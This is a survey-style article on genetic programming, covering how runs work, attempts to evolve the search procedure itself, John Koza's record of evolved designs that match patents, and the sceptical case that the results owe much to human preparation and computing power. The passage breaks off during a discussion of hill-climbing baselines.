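# Genetic programming's record of invention and the difficulty of evolving the search procedure itself

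## How genetic programming works and what it means to evolve the search

Genetic programming is a method for making a computer write programs by selection and inheritance. It keeps a population of candidate programs, runs each one to see how well it does a given task, and makes new programs by recombining and altering the better ones. It belongs to evolutionary computation, the family of search methods modelled on natural selection, and differs from the others in that it evolves executable programs. The computer scientist John Koza and his collaborators did the most to establish it, and used it to recreate patented inventions and to obtain a patent on a new one.

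A person designs many parts of a genetic programming system, such as the rule for combining two programs or how strongly selection favours the best ones. Those parts are code, so in principle the same method can breed them. Researchers call this meta-genetic programming. It is difficult because a computer can score a formula in microseconds but can generally judge a search procedure only by running it, often many times.

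### A run from start to finish

A run is one complete search, from a random starting population to a stopping point. *Genetic Programming* (Langdon, Poli and colleagues, 2008) lists five things a person has to settle before a run begins: the terminal set, the function set, the fitness measure, the control parameters and the rule for stopping. Terminals are the inputs and constants a program may use. Functions are the operations it may perform on them, such as addition or an if-test. Together they make up the language of the search, which cannot find a solution that this language cannot express. The fitness measure turns a program's behaviour into a score, and is often the only place where the person states what the program is for.

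Most systems store a program as a tree. The tree for the formula 1 + x·x has a plus sign at the top, with two branches below it. One branch is the constant 1, and the other is a multiplication sign whose two branches are both x. The same tree can be written as (+ 1 (* x x)), with each operation before its arguments.

A run starts with random trees. The system picks a function for the top node, then fills each branch with another function or a terminal until it reaches a depth limit, where only terminals are allowed. Nearly all of these first programs are bad, but some are less bad than others, which is enough for selection to begin.

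Next the system runs every program and scores it, usually on a set of different inputs called fitness cases. Scoring one program on all its cases counts as one fitness evaluation. The system then chooses parents at random, favouring programs with better scores. In tournament selection, the most common method, it draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them. A mediocre program can therefore become a parent even if the best program in the population does not.

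Variation operators are rules for making a new program from old ones. Subtree crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the branch at one node with the branch at the other. Subtree mutation replaces a random branch of a single parent with a new one. In the typical proportions given by Langdon and colleagues, crossover makes about 90% of the new population, plain copying makes about 8%, and mutation and operations that rearrange a program's subroutines make roughly 1% each. Because crossover can put any branch anywhere, every function has to accept any input it may receive. Division, for example, usually comes in a "protected" version that returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

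The new programs form the next generation, and the cycle of scoring, selection and variation repeats until a program is good enough or the run reaches its generation limit. The result is normally the best program found during the run.

### A worked example

Langdon and colleagues illustrate all this with a population of four. The data are 21 points on the curve x² + x + 1, taken at x = −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0. The terminals are x and random constants, and the functions are the four operations of arithmetic. Fitness is the sum of the absolute errors at the 21 points, so a lower score is better and zero is a perfect fit. Here is the random starting population:

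| Program | Tree | Formula | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (- (+ x 1) 0) | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| B | (+ 1 (* x x)) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| C | (+ 2 0) | 2 | 17.98 |
| D | (* x (- -1 -2)) | x | 28.7 |

Program A misses the target by x² at each of the 21 points, and these errors add up to 7.7. Although it is a straight line and the target is a parabola, it is the best of the four programs.

Suppose selection copies A unchanged into the next generation and picks C for mutation. The mutation replaces C's constant 2 with a new random branch, x divided by x, which equals 1. The program now computes the constant 1, and its error drops from 17.98 to 11.0.

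The remaining two places go to the children of A and B. Crossover happens to cut A at its plus sign and B at the first x under its multiplication sign. Square brackets mark the two cuts:

```
   Parent A          Parent B            Child

      -                 +                  +
     / \               / \                / \
   [+]  0             1   *              1   *
   / \                   / \                / \
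  x   1                [x]  x              +   x


/ \


x   1

    x + 1             x² + 1          1 + (x + 1)·x
```

The child multiplies out to x² + x + 1, so its error is zero and the run stops. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 page from Koza's company, describes the same exchange and also shows the other child, which is A with its plus branch replaced by B's x. That child computes x and is worse than either parent.

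The example is much easier than real problems. Each parent has five nodes, so there are 25 possible pairs of cutting points, seven of which produce a perfect child. In practice, populations contain thousands or millions of programs, and a run may well end without a solution.

### What a run costs

Researchers usually measure the computation in a run by multiplying the population size by the number of generations. A population of 1,000 programs bred for 50 generations requires 50,000 fitness evaluations. Edmonds (2001), in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, uses this method to count 55,800 evaluations for an ordinary run with 600 programs that reached its solution after 93 generations. The figure slightly overstates the work, since a program copied unchanged already has its score, but it is simple and allows comparison between systems.

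Evaluations are a sensible unit because they take most of the time. Making a child means cutting and pasting a tree, whereas scoring it means executing it on every fitness case. With 21 cases, as in the example above, 50,000 evaluations are 1.05 million executions of small formulas, which a modern computer handles easily. If each evaluation were a one-second simulation, the same run would take about 14 hours on a single processor.

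Every step involves chance, from generating the first trees to choosing the parents and the cutting points. Two runs with identical settings can therefore produce very different programs, so a single run is weak evidence of how well its settings work.

### Origins

The idea of genetic programming is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces it to a 1948 essay in which Alan Turing named three routes to machine intelligence, one of them a "genetical or evolutionary search by which a combination of genes is looked for". In 1950 Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Koza points out that Turing did not envisage a population or anything like sexual recombination. John Holland of the University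 of Michigan added both in the genetic algorithm, which he described in a 1975 book. Others then moved from strings of symbols towards structures more like programs. Stephen Smith evolved variable-length sets of if-then rules in 1980, and Richard Forsyth evolved logical expressions in 1981.

Nichael Cramer came closest to the modern form in 1985. According to Langdon, who keeps the field's bibliography, Cramer first wrote programs as lists of statements, ran into trouble with crossover, and switched to a language with nested statements, which made each program a tree and let crossover exchange subtrees. The system evolved a program that multiplies numbers. Jürgen Schmidhuber was doing similar work in Munich. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for D Dickmanns* lists a 1987 report by Dickmanns, Schmidhuber and Winklhofer on a genetic algorithm written in Prolog, and Schmidhuber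 wrote a thesis that year on systems that learn how to learn.

Koza, a former student of Holland's who had made a fortune in scratch-off lottery tickets, did a first run in October 1987 and in 1992 published the book that gave the field its name. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, credit Koza with founding the modern field, and think his key innovations were probably subtree crossover and the large collection of test problems. Cramer's second language makes subtree crossover look less new than the collection of problems. Nobody before Koza had applied one method to dozens of unrelated problems and shown that it could handle them.

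### Four things to evolve above the base level

The search procedure is everything that determines how a run proceeds: the representation, the selection scheme, the variation operators and the numerical settings. Searching for a solution to a problem is the base level, and searching for a better way to conduct that search is the meta level. Work at the meta level goes by several names, including "meta-black-box optimization", which appears in the title of the survey *Toward Automated Algorithm Design* (2024). A black box is a problem that a search can probe only by trying candidates and reading their scores. "Evolving the search" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much of the procedure people still decide.

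The most modest way to evolve the search is to evolve its numerical settings. *Evolving the Structure of Evolution Strategies* (van Rijn, Wang and colleagues, 2016) does this with a mutation rate that itself mutates. Each candidate carries its own mutation rate alongside its proposed solution. When the system makes a child, it first nudges the inherited rate up or down, then alters the rest of the child at the new rate. A rate that tends to produce good children survives along with them, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The rate adjusts during the run, so no extra runs are needed to tune it. However, this method changes only how often mutation occurs, and the programmer still determines what a mutation does.

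Variation operators can evolve in form as well as in frequency, provided they too are programs. Edmonds writes each operator as a small tree. One of its terminals, rand1, stands for the first parent with a randomly chosen node marked, and rand2 for the second parent likewise. A function called subs takes the branch at the mark in its first argument and grafts it onto the mark in its second. The operator

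(subs rand1 rand2)

is then half of ordinary crossover. Applied to programs A and B with the marks where the brackets stood, it yields the perfect child of the worked example. Now change one leaf, and put in place of rand1 the terminal bott2, which means the second parent marked at its top node. The new operator ignores the first parent altogether and grafts a copy of the whole second parent into a random spot in itself. A single small mutation has turned crossover into a kind of self-duplication, which no adjustment of a crossover rate could do.

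Edmonds keeps a population of such operators alongside the population of solutions. Each operator's score depends mainly on the average proportional change in fitness from its input programs to its output programs. This is meta-genetic programming in the strict sense, since the operators are themselves program trees. Selection and the settings stay fixed.

Evolving the whole search algorithm lets those remaining parts vary too. Van Rijn and colleagues start from a well-known method for problems whose solutions are lists of real numbers. The method samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Over the years, researchers had proposed many modifications to it, mostly one at a time. Van Rijn and colleagues turn eleven of these into modules, nine with two options and two with three, which gives 2⁹ × 3² = 4,608 different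 algorithms. A string of eleven digits specifies each algorithm. For instance, a 1 in the second place lets parents compete with their own children for survival. A genetic algorithm then breeds the strings, scoring each one by building the algorithm it describes and running that algorithm repeatedly on test problems.

Here the candidates are combinations of modules that people wrote, so the search can find new combinations but no new modules. A more ambitious version would let the meta level write the algorithm's code freely. Either way, each candidate is a complete search procedure. Even if judging it takes only one run of the size counted above, a single evaluation at the meta level requires 50,000 evaluations at the base level.

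All these arrangements have a top level that does not evolve. In Edmonds's experiments, ten hand-written operators breed the operators that breed the solutions. Nine of the ten cut and graft, and one only copies. Adding another evolving population above them would still leave a fixed level at the top. The alternative is a procedure that acts on itself. Edmonds sketches one in which the population of operators also supplies the operators for its own reproduction, though he doubts that the same operators would be best for breeding both solutions and operators.

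Autoconstruction does away with the separate population. The standard example is PushGP, a system by the computer scientist Lee Spector. As Langdon and colleagues describe it, evolving programs in PushGP can build their own crossover and produce their own offspring. Its programming language, Push, keeps a separate stack, or pile of working values, for each type of data, and one of the types is program code. A running program can therefore put all or part of itself on the code stack, alter it with ordinary instructions, and leave the result as its child. The instructions that do this are part of the program, so the child inherits them in altered form and may make its own children differently. Spector had to forbid exact self-copying, because copies of one program can fill the population and wipe out its diversity. Such a system doesn't need to score a program's way of making children separately,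 because a program that makes them badly leaves poor descendants and its line dies out.

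## The case that genetic programming invents: John Koza's record

In the work John Koza is known for, people designed the search procedure and only the solutions evolved. The case that such a search can invent rests on a long list of evolved designs, many of which do the same job as devices people had already patented.

### What counts as human-competitive

Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play checkers, said in 1983 that the aim of the field was to get machines to do things that we would put down to intelligence if a person did them. Opinions differ on what takes intelligence, so Koza's group looked for comparisons with work that other people had already judged. Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

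- A. It matches an invention that once received a patent, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
- B. It equals or beats a result that counted as new science when a peer-reviewed journal published it.
- C. It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- D. It is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, whether or not a machine produced it.
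- E. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem for which people have found better and better solutions.
- F. It equals or beats a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of its discovery.
- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against human players or human-written programs.

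Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Koza's list includes a program for the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football tournament, which counts because it held its own, finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

Criterion A became the group's favourite for a practical reason. In 2001 a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* asked Koza how soon the system would invent something nobody had thought of. "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it," he answered, explaining that an expert would have to examine tens of thousands of surviving programs to find out. A patented device avoids this problem because its specification gives the search a target, and a patent examiner has already decided that the device was new and not obvious.

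By 2003, genetic programming had produced 36 human-competitive results. According to *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, 15 of these infringed or matched the function of twentieth-century patents, six did the same for patents from 2000 or later, and two were patentable new inventions. *John Koza's Publications*, an annotated list of his group's work, mentions the other 13, which did not involve patents.

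Seven years later Koza counted 76 results, 31 of them related to patents. One matched a nineteenth-century invention, 21 matched twentieth-century inventions and seven matched twenty-first-century inventions, a group in which Koza includes the year 2000. The other two were the same new inventions he had counted before. By then the record was no longer the work of one laboratory, since Koza was an author of only about half the results. Lee Spector and colleagues had evolved quantum algorithms better than any published. Hod Lipson had evolved a mechanical linkage that draws a straight line, a problem for which Robert Willis had patented a solution in Britain in 1841. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues had used genetic programming to repair faulty software.

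Koza compiled this list himself, but other judges had recognised some of the results on it. The annual Humies Awards have honoured human-competitive results from all of evolutionary computation since 2004, and 31 entries on the list had received a prize or an honourable mention. The awards also kept the criteria in use. *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive ("HUMIE") winners*, by Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, lists the same eight categories.

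### A filter grown from two wires

The best-known entry is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow oscillations through and blocks fast ones. Loudspeakers use such filters to send only the bass to the woofer. George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph patented the classic design, which engineers now call the ladder filter, as *Electric Wave Filter* (Campbell, 1917). He applied for the patent in July 1915 and received it in May 1917.

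In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues gave their system the task of designing a filter that passes frequencies below 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) and suppresses those above 2,000. The system could use only inductors, which are coils that impede high frequencies more than low ones, and capacitors, which do the opposite. The search had to determine which components the circuit has and how they connect (its topology), as well as the size of each component.

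Koza and colleagues evolved instructions for building a circuit rather than the circuit diagram itself, because circuits contain loops and program trees do not. Each program starts from an "embryo", which for this problem consists of an input signal, an output, two fixed resistors and two modifiable wires. The embryo does nothing interesting on its own. The program has one branch for each modifiable wire, and its functions change the circuit step by step until none are left to carry out.

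At every stage, a marker called a writing head shows which wire or component the next function will change. The function C turns the marked item into a capacitor, and L turns it into an inductor. Each function has a small subtree of additions and subtractions that computes a number, which sets the component's value on a logarithmic scale covering ten orders of magnitude.

Other functions change the topology. SERIES puts a copy of the marked component and a new wire in line with the original. If L has just made an inductor, SERIES gives a chain of two inductors and a wire, and a later C can turn that wire into a capacitor. Other functions make parallel paths, connect a point to ground, or join distant parts of the circuit. END removes the marker, so that part of the design no longer changes. Crossover can exchange only branches of the same kind, so it never puts a building instruction where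 a number should be.

The judge is SPICE, a standard circuit simulator of 217,000 lines, which Koza and colleagues modified to run inside their system. The finished circuit goes to SPICE as a table of components and connections, and SPICE calculates the output voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 to 100,000 hertz. The ideal output is 1 volt at the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 hertz and 0 volts at the 35 frequencies from 2,000 hertz upwards. The five in between do not count. The score is a weighted sum of the errors:

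F = Σ wᵢ · |Vᵢ − targetᵢ|

Here Vᵢ is the voltage at frequency i. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the error is acceptable and 10 if it is not. In the band the filter should pass, an error of up to 30 millivolts is acceptable, so an output of 0.98 volts adds 0.02 to the score while 0.96 volts adds 0.4. In the band it should block, only errors of up to 1 millivolt are acceptable. A lower score is better, as in the curve-fitting example.

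The population was 640,000 programs, 10,000 on each of 64 processors. The processors formed a grid, and in every generation each one sent 2% of its programs to each of its four neighbours. This let good designs spread without any one of them taking over the whole population at once.

SPICE could not simulate most of the random circuits in generation 0, and these received a penalty score of 100 million. The best circuit of that generation had a single working part, a capacitor between the signal path and ground. It was a poor filter, but it drained away some of the high frequencies.

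Koza finds the same pattern in other successful runs and gives a reason for it. If a circuit has several working parts, each must be in the right place and have a value that suits the others, which hardly ever happens by chance. A single working part needs no such coordination, so selection can favor it and later generations can add to it.

In generation 32 of one run, the search reached a circuit that met the specification at all 101 frequencies. Its score was 0.00781, which works out at an average error of less than a tenth of a millivolt over the 96 frequencies that counted. Inductors ran along the signal path and capacitors led from it to ground, in seven repeated sections, or rungs. The first three rungs of such a ladder look like this:

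```
signal in ──L──┬──L──┬──L──┬── ...  ── signal out
               │     │     │
               C     C     C
               │     │     │
ground    ─────┴─────┴─────┴── ...  ──
```

Each inductor impedes high frequencies, each capacitor diverts some of what remains to ground, and the next rung does the same. The capacitor in generation 0 is already half a rung. According to Koza, the finished circuit infringes Campbell's patent. Evolving it took about 21 million fitness evaluations, calculated as population times generations, and each evaluation was a circuit simulation.

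Koza and colleagues were impressed by how little electrical theory they had put into the search. It had no rules for designing filters and none of the mathematics engineers use to do it. Its knowledge of circuits came from SPICE, which predicts how a given circuit will behave but cannot propose a better one.

The same set-up also worked on related problems. To get a high-pass filter, which blocks low frequencies and passes high ones, Koza and colleagues changed only the fitness measure. The evolved circuit was again a ladder, but with capacitors along the signal path and inductors leading to ground. Engineers know this swap well and can derive it from the equations of the two components, whereas the search found it by trial. Further low-pass runs produced two other known designs, including the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* describes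 a circuit with two outputs, one for a woofer and one for a tweeter, whose woofer half is a three-rung ladder.

Koza and colleagues report six quite different circuits, each of which took at most two runs to evolve. One was evolved to steer a robot to a given point in the least possible time. Because the robot moves at constant speed and cannot turn on the spot, it sometimes has to veer away from a nearby target before circling back to it. The fitness measure rewarded only short travel times and included no information about this manoeuvre, but the evolved circuit uses it. Its total time over 72 test targets was 1.541 hours, against a known optimum of 1.518.

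A Popular Science profile of Koza dates the breakthrough to October 1995. In that account, Koza showed a drawing of an evolved circuit to a colleague, who recognised it as a low-pass filter, and Koza then learned that somebody had patented it. Any successful search for a low-pass filter would produce one, so the new information was the patent, which suggested that other patented circuits could serve as tests.

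In *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, genetic programming first reinvents Campbell's filter from 1917. The paper then adds a non-technical requirement that a design must not have the key characteristics of any previously known one, and genetic programming produces new solutions. The search can aim for novelty in this case because people have specified what to avoid.

### Recent patents and designs that avoid them

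Until early 2001, as Koza told MIT Technology Review, the newest patent that the group had matched dated from 1974. Koza then turned to patents from 2000 onwards. Engineers of that time already had conventional design software, so their patents made a harder test than Campbell's. Five months later the group had matched two, and it stopped when it had six:

- a circuit whose output is the cube of its input (Cipriani and Takeshian, 2000)
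- a variable capacitor with both analog and digital parts (Aytur, 2000)
- a voltage-to-current converter (Ikeuchi and Tokuda, 2000)
- a low-voltage balun, which links balanced and unbalanced signal lines (Lee, 2001)
- a circuit that acts as a heavy electrical load for testing (Daun-Lindberg and Miller, 2001)
- a tunable filter for use on a chip (Irvine and Kolb, 2001)

Evolved circuits performed the functions of all six patented circuits, but only the last evolved circuit infringed. A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements that define the invention, and a device infringes if it has every element of at least one claim. According to a summary in *John Koza's Publications*, the other five evolved circuits match some elements of various claims but not all of them. Their owners could in principle have sold them without a licence.

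A second group of patents came from optics. In *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming*, Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones (2005) evolved eyepieces for instruments such as telescopes. Human designers usually start by adjusting one of the thousands of published designs, but the evolutionary search started from random lenses, without a preset number or arrangement.

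Optical designers describe a lens system with a table in which each row gives a surface's curvature, the distance to the next surface, and the material in between (air or a particular glass). The evolved programs had only one important function, which added a row to this table. A ray tracer then simulated light passing through the lens system, and the fitness measure added up penalties for blurring, distortion, colour errors and a wrong focal length. Once a design was good enough optically, the fitness measure also added a penalty for each lens.

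Around 75,000 designs made up the population. Crossover produced only 30% of each new generation, far below its usual share. Another 30% came from changing numbers and 30% from replacing a glass with a similar one in the manufacturer's catalogue. Koza and colleagues chose these rates because there was little tree structure to recombine, while the choice of glass mattered a great deal. The evolved eyepieces compare with the patented ones as follows:

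| Patent | Generation | The evolved eyepiece |
|---|---|---|
| Konig, 1940; Tackaberry and Muller, 1958 | 490 | Infringes Konig's patent; narrowly avoids the later one |
| Ludewig, 1953 | 257 | Same number of lenses; distortion of 2.39% against 2.74% |
| Scidmore, 1968 | 299 | Same number of lenses, in one group fewer; same 80-degree field of view |
| Nagler, 1985 | 300 | Ten lenses in two groups, against six lenses in four; same 70-degree field |
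| Koizumi and Watanabe, 2000 | 295 | Different arrangement; 65-degree field where the patent's goal was more than 55 |

The first row covers two patents because Tackaberry and Muller's design is a special case of Konig's. The search targeted the performance of their 1958 eyepiece and found a lens that meets the first claim of their patent except for one radius of curvature, which is slightly outside the permitted range. Konig's claim is broader, and the evolved lens satisfies all of it. For example, the claim requires three converging elements with air between them, and gaps that add up to at most a third of the focal length. In the evolved lens, the gaps add up to about a tenth.

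In each group, the evolved designs infringed one patent out of six. Koza argues that this is to be expected, because a set of specifications can usually be met in many ways and a patent covers only one of them, which may not be the best. The search is not given the patented solution, so nothing steers it toward that design. It also doesn't take into account the inventor's other considerations, conscious or not, unless somebody has put them into the fitness measure. Some evolved designs use the principle behind the patent in a form that its claims do not cover, and others do not resemble the inventor's solution at all.

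The eyepieces support this, and also show that "matching" a patent can be a loose description. Nagler's stated goals included a compact system of six lenses. The evolved version has the same wide view and comparable image quality but needs ten lenses, so a manufacturer might well have preferred the original. Koizumi and Watanabe's eyepiece is a better example for Koza. The evolved design has a wider field of view than their patent called for, keeps distortion within the 6% limit, and uses five lenses, meeting their aim of fewer than six.

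### A patent for evolved controllers

The two new inventions on the list are controllers. A controller keeps a machine or process at a desired setting, as cruise control does for a car's speed. Engineers call whatever it controls the plant. The most common type in industry is the PID controller, which looks at the error e, the difference between the desired output and the actual one, and calculates its correction as

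u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to errors accumulated over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The controller's performance depends on the constants that multiply these terms. If they are too low, the plant responds sluggishly, and if they are too high, it may overshoot or oscillate. Tuning rules are formulas for calculating the constants from measurements of the plant. Ziegler and Nichols published the best-known rules in 1942, and Åström and Hägglund developed improved ones in the 1990s.

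In Koza's work on controllers, the functions are the usual components of control engineering, such as adders, amplifiers, integrators and differentiators. The terminals are the desired signal and the plant's output. Early runs followed the same course as those for the filter. In one, the best controller of generation 0 did little more than subtract the plant's output from a delayed version of the desired signal, but it did act on the difference. The final controller infringed Harry Jones's 1942 patent on a controller that adds a second-derivative term to the usual three.

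Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter then tried to find something that nobody had patented, a general rule or controller that would work for a wide range of industrial plants. The search took 28.8 days on the group's cluster of 1,000 computers, compared with an average of 3.4 days for a typical run.

Genetic programming led to two inventions in controller design. The first is a set of tuning rules for PID controllers that outperform the Ziegler–Nichols and Åström–Hägglund rules. The second is a group of three non-PID controllers that outperform PID controllers tuned with either of those older sets. Keane, Koza and Streeter applied for a patent in July 2002, and US patent 6,847,851 was granted on 25 January 2005.

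This result answers the complaint that the group only reinvented things. The search had no patented solution to aim at, and the rules it had to beat came from experts in a mature field. Popular Science emphasized that the examiner did not know a computer had produced the design, and called the patent the method's first real Turing test. The comparison is apt in one respect, because the examiner judged the invention without making allowances for its origin. But a patent certifies only that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, not that anyone wants to buy it. In the same profile, Koza named commercial success as the next goal.

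### An antenna for a spacecraft

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, but the antenna that Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission also had to work as a physical object. The mission, which was to test new spacecraft technologies, needed an antenna with both a wide beam and a wide range of frequencies, a difficult combination. According to Popular Science, Lohn had no background in antenna design.

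The programs drew antennas mainly by adding straight pieces of wire, each at a given length and angle from the current position. A simulator then calculated how the resulting shape would perform. After several hundred generations, the search produced a shape that Lohn compared to a bent paper clip and at first took for a mistake. He had it built and tested in a chamber, where it met NASA's requirements. The antenna won a gold award at the first Humies in 2004 and was about to go into space when Popular Science went to press.

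The antenna is perhaps the clearest example on the list of a design that people were unlikely to find. Lohn remarked that textbooks have no chapter on crooked wire antennas. Engineers tend to work with regular shapes, which they can analyse and describe, but a search that scores every shape in a simulator need not favour regular ones. Measurements in the test chamber also ruled out the possibility that the design worked only because of an error in the simulator.

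Koza argues from the antenna, lens and circuit results that a person doesn't need deep knowledge of a field to choose a good set of functions for it. In each case the functions came directly from notation that engineers in the field already used: a table of lens surfaces, a list of circuit components, a drawing made of wire segments. Koza calls these native representations. They are not necessarily the most efficient, but they were good enough, which suggests to Koza that the method should transfer easily to other kinds of design, though critics put the human contribution much higher. They also make the results readable, so an engineer can check an evolved lens table in the same way as any other.

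### More computing power, better results

Koza's last argument concerns the trend. Genetic programming is easy to divide among many processors, because each can score its own programs without waiting for the others, and the group moved to faster machines whenever it could. Between 1987 and 2002 it used five computer systems, which produced 28 human-competitive results:

| System | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
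|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-processor Transtech machine | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-processor Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-processor Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-processor Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The last system was 13,900 times as fast as the first. Koza counts the month-long controller run as a further step because it used nearly ten times the computation of an ordinary run on the same machine. This brings the total increase in computation to about five orders of magnitude.

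Faster machines did not always produce more results. The Alpha machine was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced two results, compared with the Parsytec's twelve. Koza puts more weight on the kind of result than on the number. The Lisp machine solved toy problems from the artificial intelligence literature. The Transtech machine produced the first human-competitive results, which were unrelated to patents. The Parsytec machine then matched inventions patented in the twentieth century, and the Pentium cluster matched more recently patented ones. The cluster's longest run then led to the new patent. Each step up in difficulty came with roughly a tenfold increase in computation.

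Koza acknowledges that such comparisons are rough. The machines had different processors and communication systems, and for most problems the simulator used more computer time than the evolutionary search. The group's methods also changed during these years, so the table cannot separate what the hardware contributed from what the researchers had learned. It does support the more modest claim that genetic programming could make use of more computing power. Many search methods stop improving at some point however long they run, but genetic programming had not done so over this range.

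In 2010 Koza forecast from this record that faster computers would bring a growing flow of human-competitive results, including more intricate designs. The runs that matched the six recent circuit patents had taken about 80 hours each. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in ten years, and the same run would take 48 minutes. After another ten years it would take about half a minute. (Koza's paper says 48 seconds, but a hundredth of 48 minutes is 29 seconds.) Researchers could use the savings to run many more searches or to attempt much harder problems in the original 80 hours, and Koza expected them to do both.

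Koza thought genetic programming most promising where finding the form of a solution is a major part of the problem, where mathematics gives no direct answer, and where people can state clearly what they want but don't know how to program it. An approximate solution also has to be acceptable, and there must be a good simulator to measure the candidates, as there was for circuits, lenses and antennas.

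## The case that the record owes much to human preparation and computing power

Under Koza's conditions for success, people have a good deal to do before a run begins. A sceptic can therefore accept every result on Koza's list and still doubt the claim, made in the 2006 Popular Science profile, that genetic programming solves complex engineering problems "with virtually no human guidance".

### What people put in before the run

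*Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) lists what people prepared for the low-pass filter. They gave the search 15 functions for building a circuit. Two of them make a capacitor or an inductor, and most of the others determine how the parts connect. People also designed the embryo, gave each program two branches of at most 200 nodes, and decided how large an error to tolerate at each frequency.

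Some of these choices steered the search towards Campbell's design. The evolved filter infringes a claim in Campbell's patent that describes a line of sections, each with an inductor and a capacitor, one in series with the line and the other across it. The search could use only inductors and capacitors. It also had ready-made functions for putting parts in series and for connecting a point to ground, so whoever chose those functions had arguably done part of Campbell's work already.

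Koza replies that such choices take little insight, because the functions come from the notation engineers already use. For the lenses, he says the group needed only "syntactic information" about how to write down a lens system, and no optical mathematics or rules of thumb. That is a fair description of the lens table, but the group also used its knowledge of how much the choice of glass mattered when it set unusual rates of variation for the lens runs. Notation also contains knowledge. The lens table lists curvature, distance and material because opticians worked out long ago that these determine where the light goes.

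Koza also proposes comparing methods by their "AI ratio", listed as "A/I ratio" among the keywords of *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2000). This is the ratio of what the artificial method delivers (A) to the intelligence that people supply (I). Koza believes genetic programming has a high ratio, meaning that it delivers a lot while people supply little.

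Nobody can calculate this ratio, since neither quantity has a unit, and even a rough estimate depends on what counts as human input. People wrote SPICE using decades of knowledge about electrical components. The ratio for the filter is low if that work counts, and much higher if only the work for the particular problem counts. It rises further when the same set-up is reused for another problem, as with the high-pass filter, which required only a new fitness measure. Counting problem by problem makes sense for an engineer deciding whether to use the method, because the simulator already exists, but it is a poor guide to how much of an invention came from the machine.

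### Knowing that a solution exists

The people who set up the search also know from the patent that the problem can be solved and what a solution achieves. Inventors often have to work without knowing either. If a run fails to produce a filter that somebody has already built, the researchers know that the fault lies in their set-up or the length of the run, so they can adjust the functions and try again. By contrast, an inventor whose attempt fails may be trying to do something impossible.

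Koza's infringement figures partly rebut this objection, since searches given a patented target did not usually arrive at the patented arrangement. But the researchers still took their specifications from patents, and a well-chosen goal can help a search even if the search meets it with a different design.

The two new controllers are a better test, because no patent contained the answer. Nobody could be sure that better tuning rules existed, or that a month on 1,000 computers would be enough to find them. But the Ziegler–Nichols rules and the later Åström–Hägglund rules gave the group a standard to beat, and the improvement from one to the other made a further improvement plausible. Koza lists both controllers under criterion E, which is for long-standing problems that people have solved better and better. Human engineers start from the same kind of benchmark, so this help does not make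 the controllers any less inventive, but people had already found a worthwhile problem and a way to measure progress on it.

Other entries on the list also addressed problems with no known answer. In the April 2004 version, ten of the 37 entries are claimed to meet criterion D, which covers results publishable as new science in their own right. One is a rule for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours. The rule has to make the cells determine whether more of them started as ones or as zeros, and the evolved rule did this better than any that people had written at the time. Another entry is a protocol for sending information through a quantum gate that researchers had thought could not be used in that way. So the objection about known solutions is a good reason to discount many of the patent results, but it does not apply to the whole record.

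### Hill climbing on Koza's own problems

The results may also be due mostly to the simulator and the score, in which case a much simpler search would have found the same designs. The usual candidate is hill climbing, which keeps one program instead of a population. It repeatedly makes a random change to the program and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well.

Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, took a task from Koza's 1992 book, building circuits out of simple logical operations. Koza had shown that genetic programming was more efficient on this task than generating and testing random programs. Lang found that hill climbing was more efficient still. Lang's hill climber crossed its best program so far with random programs, whereas genetic programming would have crossed it with other successful ones. The usual argument for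 crossover is that it combines good pieces from good parents. Lang suggests that, on this task at least, pieces of successful programs may have had no special value.

Koza replied immediately with a 24-page rebuttal, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled "Hill climbing beats genetic search"* (Koza, 1995), which he distributed on 11 July 1995 at the machine learning conference in Tahoe City, California. The 2004 tutorial gives Koza's general reason for preferring a population. A hill climber can get stuck on a program that every small change makes worse, even though a far better program exists elsewhere. Genetic programming spends some of its trials on candidates known to be inferior, and one of them may lead to the better program.

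How much this matters depends on how often a hill climber gets stuck. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, tested hill climbing on the 11-multiplexer, another of Koza's early problems. The program receives eleven bits. Three of them form an address from 0 to 7, and the program must output the bit at that address among the other eight. Its score is the number of correct outputs across all 2,048 possible inputs.

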